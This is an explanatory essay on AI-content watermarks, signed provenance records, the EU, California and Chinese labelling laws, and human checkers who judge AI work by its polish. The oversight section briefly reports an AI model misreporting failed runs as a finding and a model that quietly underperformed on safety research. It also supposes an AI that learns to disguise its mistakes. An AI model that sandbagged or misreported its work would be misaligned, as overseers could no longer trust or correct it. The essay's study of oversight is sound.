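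A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable's choices and almost none in two older Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed a shift about as large. Better evidence came later, when Anthropic added the watermark to the two older models and one of them developed the same pattern without refusing any requests. Getting this evidence took tens of thousands of requests, and it bears only on whether a model is marked, not on who wrote a given essay.

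Ordinary readers cannot detect a text watermark themselves. They have to get access to the company's detector and then trust it.

### Signed records

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and most products call the records Content Credentials. When a program or camera saves a file, it writes a short statement, for instance that this program generated the picture at this time. It also computes a fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters the file's contents, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate shows whose key it is. An editing program can add its own signed entry, so the record becomes a history of the file.

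Making and checking a provenance record require different keys, so letting everyone check it doesn't help forgers. The record can also contain far more than a watermark, such as the date and any edits.

A provenance record can be lost because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. A screenshot has no record, and Anthropic lists format conversion and re-saving among the other ways a file can lose one. People do these things every day without meaning to deceive anyone.

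| | Hidden watermark | Signed provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the words, pixels or sound | In data attached to the file |
| What it shows if found | A given company's system probably made or changed some of the content | Who signed the file, what they stated about it, and that nobody has altered it since |
| Who can check it | Whoever has the detector | Anyone with a program that reads the standard |
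| Usual ways of losing it | Heavy editing, or too little text | Screenshots, conversion, re-saving |
| What a forger needs | The secret key, or a flaw in the method | The signer's private key, or a device that signs too readily |

A valid signature on a provenance record ties the record's statement to a signer who has a reputation to lose. This makes it a better signal than grain or typos, though the statement can still be false.

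### Sora's logo

OpenAI's video app Sora, released on 30 September 2025, put a visible Sora logo that moved around the picture on each clip and a C2PA provenance record in each downloaded file. OpenAI told WBUR for *Can we even trust videos anymore?* that it also had internal systems for determining whether a video had come from Sora.

Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* describes how, within a week, people had posted guides on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok to removing the logo. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos online, told Axios that some of the removal tools were nearly perfect, especially on simple clips, though others left a "spongy block" where the logo had been. OpenAI soon offered developers a better version, Sora 2 Pro, whose videos had no visible logo.

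meadowlakeNOW's *Fact File* (2025), a report by the Canadian Press, mentions a fake video of American immigration officers arresting workers, in which the maker had covered the logo with an icon. It also mentions a clip, with the logo in plain view, of a dog saving a baby from an eagle, one of several such videos that fooled people. So the logo stayed on some clips and viewers overlooked it, as many did with the labels on the bull shark video. Where the maker cared most about being believed, it had gone.

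Signalling theory would predict the removal. A strong candidate wants the employer to see the good letter, but a person passing off a Sora clip as news wants nobody to see the logo. Most people who make AI videos for fun don't mind the logo, and the few who do are the ones viewers would like to identify. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated, which gives even honest makers some reason to remove the mark.

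The C2PA record was even easier to lose than the logo. To benefit from it, a viewer needed the original file and a reason to check it, and a person scrolling through TikTok had neither. The platform would have had to read the record and show a label, which it couldn't do if someone's phone had already discarded the record. People try to remove hidden watermarks too, as they did the logo. Indicator, a publication about online deception, noted in May 2026 that websites already claimed to remove SynthID marks.

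### What the law requires

Three large jurisdictions now require companies to mark AI content. All three put the main duty on the companies that run generators, which are much easier to find than the people who use them.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake or to write about matters of public interest has to disclose it, though text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, stresses that the duties bind both groups. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

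Generators already on the market in August had a transition period, which seems to have ended on 2 December, when BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that the marking duties now applied. A voluntary code of practice sets out what providers should do. About 190 organisations have signed it, by Anthropic's count. Google signed in July, as Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

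California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, after lawmakers had postponed it from January. It requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and run a free tool that lets the public check for the provider's marks. The Act doesn't cover text. Starting in 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data they find.

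China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, are the oldest of the three and require the most of platforms. Generators must add both a visible label and a label in the file's metadata. Platforms then check each upload and label it as AI-generated if the metadata shows this, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if neither applies but the platform finds other traces of AI. Because the third label relies on such traces, a platform can still mistake a real video for a fake, which is the problem marks were meant to solve.

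| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties in force | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Later dates | 2 December 2026 for older generators | 2027 for platforms, 2028 for cameras and phones | None |
| Covers text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visible label | For deepfakes and some public-interest text | Optional for the user | Required, with some exceptions |

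These laws have changed what companies do. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no dependable way to limit the mark to Europe, and by December its list of marked models went back to Claude Opus 3. But the laws reach only providers who can be fined. Language models with downloadable weights are a particular gap, because methods like SynthID-Text act when the software picks the next word, and a person who runs a model at home controls that software.

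### Reading a missing mark

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 clips in a feed are AI-made, and the platform detects a mark on 60 of them and labels those. Of the 940 unlabelled clips, 40 are AI-made, or 4.3%, compared with 10% of the whole feed. A viewer who knew this would be right to trust an unlabelled clip a little more than a clip in a feed without labels.

The 100 AI clips might include 20 meant to deceive, whose makers all avoid marks, and 80 jokes and experiments. Before labelling, 20 of the 1,000 clips, or 2%, would be deceptive. Afterwards, 20 of the 940 unlabelled clips, or 2.1%, would be. Labels would identify more than half of the AI clips, but a viewer worried about deception should trust the unlabelled clips no more than before.

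When some false content carries a warning, people can become more trusting of content without one. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). Among 5,271 Americans, warnings on some false headlines made people believe those headlines slightly less, but they also made people believe the false headlines without warnings more than a control group that saw no warnings. The participants apparently took a missing warning to mean that somebody had checked the story and found nothing wrong. In a second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would share, and the researchers also put "verified" tags on some of the true headlines. The effect then disappeared, and even reversed slightly, because it was now clear that nobody had checked the untagged headlines.

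Those warnings concerned whether claims were true. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), by Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues, tested AI labels by asking more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union to judge claims that came with a picture. Labeling an AI picture made the accompanying claim less credible, whether the claim was true or false. When some pictures had AI labels, people also found false claims more credible if they came with human-made photographs.

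The last finding matters because a photograph can mislead without AI. A real picture of a flood in one country can illustrate a lie about another, and it won't carry any generator's mark. The participants used the presence or absence of a label to judge whether the claim was true, which labels don't indicate. The study can't show how long this lasts. People who see labels every day and sometimes catch an unlabelled fake may learn how little a missing label means, though most viewers seldom find out when they have been fooled.

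Companies could help by wording the result carefully. "Not detected" is better than "no AI", and Google's page adds that its tool "is not a general AI detector". But a feed has no room for such explanations, so an unlabelled clip appears without any.

### Signing real recordings instead

The effect of the "verified" tags suggests marking real content. A camera can digitally sign each photo or video as it records it, using a key stored in the device. Several makers of professional cameras already offer this. According to daily.dev's summary of a Google announcement, the Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to do it natively, and Meta plans to label camera-captured content.

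Provenance signatures are a better signal than watermarks. An honest photographer wants to keep the signature, so nobody has to force them to. A forger also wants one but can't make it without a key. The difficulty therefore falls on the person trying to deceive, as it did when a weak candidate needed eight hours to write a letter. It also doesn't matter how many AI generators refuse to mark their output, because their clips would still be unsigned.

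Forgers can still look for a device that signs images it shouldn't. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the signing service for one of its cameras and withdrew the certificates after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken. A signature also shows only that a device recorded the light in front of it, and that light may have come from a staged scene or a screen.

Again, the larger difficulty is interpreting a missing mark. Take the same 1,000 clips, 900 of them real, and suppose 5% of the real ones have an intact signature. Those 45 are almost certainly genuine. Of the other 955, 10.5% are AI-made, up from 10% of all the clips, so a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing signature. If 95% of the real clips were signed, only 45 real clips would lack a signature, and 69% of the unsigned clips would be AI-made, so a viewer would have reason to suspect an unsigned clip.

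To reach 95%, nearly everybody would need a new phone, and apps would have to keep the record whenever people crop, forward or repost a clip. California will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer signing from 2028, but people keep their phones for years. The 45 real clips still unsigned at that stage would also become a problem, because they would come disproportionately from people with old phones, people in poorer countries, and witnesses who had removed the record because the police or an employer they had filmed might use it to trace the phone.

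Signing at capture is therefore more robust than marking AI output, but mainly for those who can prepare in advance to show that their images are authentic, such as news agencies, insurers and courts. A photographer on assignment can buy a camera that signs its images and send the original file. For years to come, a bystander who films an arrest and posts the clip through a messaging app will probably have no signature to show, and a viewer should not treat its absence as evidence for or against the clip.

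## People who check AI work and judge it by its finish

A watermark can show that a chatbot wrote a report, but not whether the report is right. Someone who asked the chatbot for the report already knows where it came from and mainly needs to know whether they can rely on it. Human oversight, in which people check an AI system's output or conduct and have the power to reject or correct it, helps only if those people can tell good work from bad.

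Checking work properly is slow, so a checker may judge it by how polished it looks. They may pass a report with clear headings, confident sentences and neat charts, and send back one with gaps and clumsy phrasing. This shortcut works as long as whoever gets the substance wrong also tends to present it badly, as people in a hurry often do.

Suppose a checker receives 100 pieces of AI work, 20 of them wrong, and accepts everything that looks finished. At first, 90% of the right pieces look finished but only 30% of the wrong ones do. The checker accepts 72 right pieces and six wrong ones, so about 8% of the accepted work is wrong. Then the AI learns to present its mistakes as neatly as its correct work, and 90% of the wrong pieces look finished too. Now 20% of the accepted work is wrong, the same share as before checking.

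| | 20 wrong, 30% of them look finished | 20 wrong, 90% look finished | 10 wrong, 90% look finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pieces accepted | 72 | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong pieces accepted | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 8% | 20% | 10% |
| Right pieces rejected | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong pieces rejected | 14 | 2 | 1 |

The checker may even think things are going better, because the number of accepted pieces has risen from 78 to 90. The last column shows an AI that makes half as many mistakes. Even then, more of the accepted work is wrong than at the start, because the remaining mistakes no longer look like mistakes.

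### Confident answers

Companies that develop language models pay people to rate the models' answers, both to compare models and to train them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what those ratings measure. One group of online workers checked 900 texts, such as news summaries and product descriptions, for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they take more effort to notice than a refusal.

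In a second experiment, the researchers secretly told the models to answer either with authority or with caution, as if they didn't know the subject. They then compared the workers' error counts with their own careful marking of a sample. The workers missed some factual errors in all the answers, and more in the assertive ones. Long words and technical terms had no such effect, so not every kind of polish hides mistakes.

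The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the raters' habits probably aren't. Those habits also affect how new models behave. Quality ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), so training a model to please raters may make it sound surer without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found some early evidence of this in Llama 2, which its developers had trained on many human ratings. It was more assertive than other models whose answers got the same scores, though a single model could differ for many reasons. Such training is like making four pictures and posting the most convincing one, though nobody involved has to intend to deceive.

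People can also pick up the confident style of AI. *Diptych* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps music producers compare their own track with a reference recording. After using it, producers often wrote longer judgments with more technical terms, such as stereo width and compression, but experts' agreement with their judgments did not increase correspondingly. Someone reading the new judgments would have had good reason to think the producers now understood their tracks better.

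In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), software engineering students rated 962 AI responses as they worked. They judged 82% perfect and only five (0.5%) seriously wrong. These are the students' own ratings, so they don't show how many responses were actually perfect. The students were less sure of their ratings when they had found minor flaws than when they had found none. But a student who finds no flaws may have missed some, and that is hard for a beginner to know.

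### Do people question finished work less?

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each with its model Claude, from one week in January 2026. Software based on Claude recorded which of 11 behaviours each conversation contained, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced a document, program, interactive tool or similar output.

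When people were making something with Claude, they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points). They were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 points), specify a format (14.5 points) and refine the result over several rounds (9.7 points). In the sample as a whole, people who refined the result were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who took the first answer, so it is odd that people who were making something questioned it less.

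Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished. It also offers two innocent explanations. Facts may matter less in designing a web page than in a legal analysis, and users may have tested the program or shown the draft to a colleague outside the conversation. Nobody rated how polished the documents and programs were, so the figures can't distinguish between these explanations. An experiment could do so by giving some users a neat version of a flawed document and others a rough version with the same flaws.

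### Workslop

In offices, people who commission AI work often pass it to someone else to check. According to Fortune (2025), researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for AI-made work that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward.

BetterUp, which sells coaching to companies, ran the survey with the Stanford lab in September 2025. Of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States, 40% had received workslop in the previous month. They reported spending an average of one hour and 51 minutes on each case, about 20 minutes more than the work would have taken if the sender had done it. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 40% who received workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 employees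 would come to more than $22 million a year.

Respondents also estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Most people can't reliably tell whether a colleague used AI, so some of that 15.4% may be ordinary bad work, just as some suspicious book reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean formulaic. But respondents could count only the workslop they noticed. The survey would miss a neat spreadsheet with a wrong total that nobody found, though it may do more harm than an empty memo that annoys its reader for two hours.

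*The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study that used an AI interviewer to ask workers about their use of AI, explains why such work gets through. Workplaces usually treat an adequate document as evidence that somebody did the work behind it. As with cover letters, this assumption was fairer when writing took a long time, and it saved managers from having to watch people work.

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, said that colleagues who didn't check their AI output had left the checking to the recipient. One complained about polished drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Another was just as annoyed by drafts that came with a request to verify them. The polished drafts are more dangerous because they need as much checking but come without a warning.

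A smaller group, 76 people, also judged by polish, taking stock formatting and phrasing as a sign that nobody had reviewed a document. This rule will flag colleagues who paste in a chatbot's first answer, but also some who checked every figure and left the formatting alone. It will miss colleagues who checked nothing but had the AI write in a plainer style.

### When experts read closely

Researchers have the same problem with scientific papers. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which is about research largely delegated to AI, argues that reviewers used to be able to infer something about the effort behind a draft from its roughness. Now a thin study can have clean figures and confident prose. *Into the Unknown* (2026) warns that a paper can seem sound even when nobody ran the experiments as described.

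In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors, chosen because they knew the subject unusually well, then graded the results.

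The agents searched the literature, repaired their own computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, which could easily have impressed somebody supervising them. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents mentioned this in their final reports. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few ways of solving a problem, saw them fail, and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which the author who graded it called "a huge leap".

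The papers weren't polished, though. Both graders found the writing hard to follow, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. A checker who judged by finish would have rejected them too. The good impression that expert reading overturned came from the working code and the lenient AI reviewer, so the case doesn't show how well the graders would have judged a bad paper that was beautifully written.

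The other AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the experts, but mixed them with so many minor ones that the agents gave them all similar weight. The AI reviewers may also have been rejecting everything, and two bad papers aren't enough to tell. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions, so they may have been harsher than usual.

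Epoch AI's staff tested six AI models on 11 tasks from their own jobs, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt and about the same information as a new employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They say they would have sent back every piece, or had somebody revise it, if a colleague had submitted it.

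In November, the staff repeated the exercise with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for employees. Even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, fell short.

Close reading can also show where people need to check less. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

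### Taking poor work as proof of low ability

Checkers who go by finish also reject good work that looks rough. In the example, the checker rejected eight correct pieces both before and after the AI's mistakes came to look as neat as the rest of its work. Those eight were 36% of the 22 rejected pieces before the change and 80% of the ten rejected pieces after it, so anyone who then judged the AI by its rejected work would have been looking mostly at correct answers.

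Raters in experiments by Hosking and colleagues thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when they contained fewer. The researchers noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. A model that admits to being unsure can therefore get a worse reputation than one that guesses confidently.

People judge each other in the same way. According to BetterUp, half of the people who receive workslop consider the sender less capable, and 37% consider them less intelligent. The document shows that the sender passed it on without improving it, but not what they could have written with more time. They may have had a deadline or been told to use more AI. In the same research, 41% of employees said that leaders had encouraged them to use AI without explaining how or why.

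An AI made the same kind of error in Epoch's tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up would have underrated the models because of the output limit.

A system may also do less than it can for reasons of its own. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

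A good result shows that a system can do a task at least once, while a bad result shows only that it failed under certain conditions. Kirgis and colleagues tried to account for this by giving the agents another day when they stopped with more than half their budget unspent, and by repeating one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software for agents. The papers still failed either way. Three failures under somewhat different conditions are better evidence of a real limit than one, but they don't rule out success with a better set-up.

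### What to check instead

When good cover letters became easy to write, employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to work histories. Someone checking AI work can likewise look for evidence that is hard to produce unless the work is right.

Tests are the most direct way to get a signal that is hard to fake, in Spence's sense. A sorting program can't pass a good test just by having tidy code. Rerunning a test takes almost no effort, but writing one takes time, and it covers only the cases the writer thought of. Tests also work only when there is a definite right answer. They can't show whether a research question was worth asking, so Epoch's staff and the NeurIPS authors had to read the work themselves to judge such questions.

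For factual writing, a checker can ask for sources and must open them to see whether they support the claims. Anthropic asked 129 people taking its Claude courses how they judge Claude's work, and they mostly checked it by comparing it with something external. At three minutes per claim, checking a report with 40 sourced claims takes two hours. Checking ten at random takes half an hour, but if four of the 40 claims are wrong, the checker has a 30% chance of missing all four. Checking 20 lowers that chance to 5%. The people Anthropic asked named lack of expertise as the biggest barrier, and sources don't remove it, because a reader may not understand them either.

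A record of the work, such as the code, the data and a log of every step, can expose mistakes that don't show in the final document. Anyone who looked through the runs of GPT-6 Astra's experiment could have seen that a fifth returned nothing. The record should come from software that saves each step automatically, since a summary that the AI writes afterwards would also need checking. Reading such records takes a lot of time. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours on their analysis, which found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

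An organisation can measure how good its checkers are by mixing in items with known answers, without telling them which ones. *EduPanel* (2026), a paper on an AI system that assesses teaching videos, planted errors in some of the system's output before experts reviewed it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct output. At those rates, about 13% of what they accepted from the 100 pieces of work in the example would have been wrong. They caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, which suggests that checkers find it harder to notice what the AI left out.

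The planted errors have to be as hard to find as real ones. Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to a different question, and the workers rated them lower than the genuine answers over 97% of the time. This showed that the workers were paying attention, but they still missed factual errors. Inventing realistic errors takes skill, and every planted item adds to the checker's workload. A handful isn't enough, because someone who catches half of all errors in the long run could easily catch three out of ten one month and seven the next. Someone also has to make sure that the planted errors don't end up in the real work.

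Thorough checking takes time, sometimes so much that the AI isn't worth using. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an AI can draft it without using any of that person's time, and a thorough check takes an hour and finds every mistake. If 20 out of 100 drafts are wrong, the person spends 100 hours checking and 60 hours redoing the wrong ones, instead of 300 hours doing everything by hand. If each check takes two and a half hours, the total is 310 hours, which is longer than working without the AI. A quick look at the formatting takes less time, but it can leave the thorough check to whoever receives the work next.

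### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act has rules on marking AI content and on human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. Companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and supply them in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The official wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

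Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Polish can encourage this, but so can a bare number on a screen if people think of the computer as objective. According to *Article 14*, a page on a website about the Act, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

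Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. An overseer who has it may reject more output of every kind, as warned viewers disbelieved real videos along with fake ones. Detection theory suggests that if the experts who checked EduPanel had become more suspicious without getting better at telling right from wrong, they could have raised their catch rate from 44% to 60%, but their false alarm rate would have risen from 10% to about 19%.

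Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems and neglecting design and context as causes of automation bias. They also doubt that a court could easily enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. For instance, a provider might put a clear warning in the manual, while the employer who bought the system gives each overseer 200 cases a day. The overseer would know about automation bias but have no time to guard against it.

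Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each caught 44% of wrong matches and wrongly disputed 10% of right ones, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would stop 69% of the wrong matches and 19% of the right ones. They would catch more wrong matches than the suspicious single overseer with the same false alarm rate, but would need twice the labour. The gain shrinks if both people trust the same convincing picture on the screen. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider a second check disproportionate, although a wrong match there can lead to an arrest or a refused claim.
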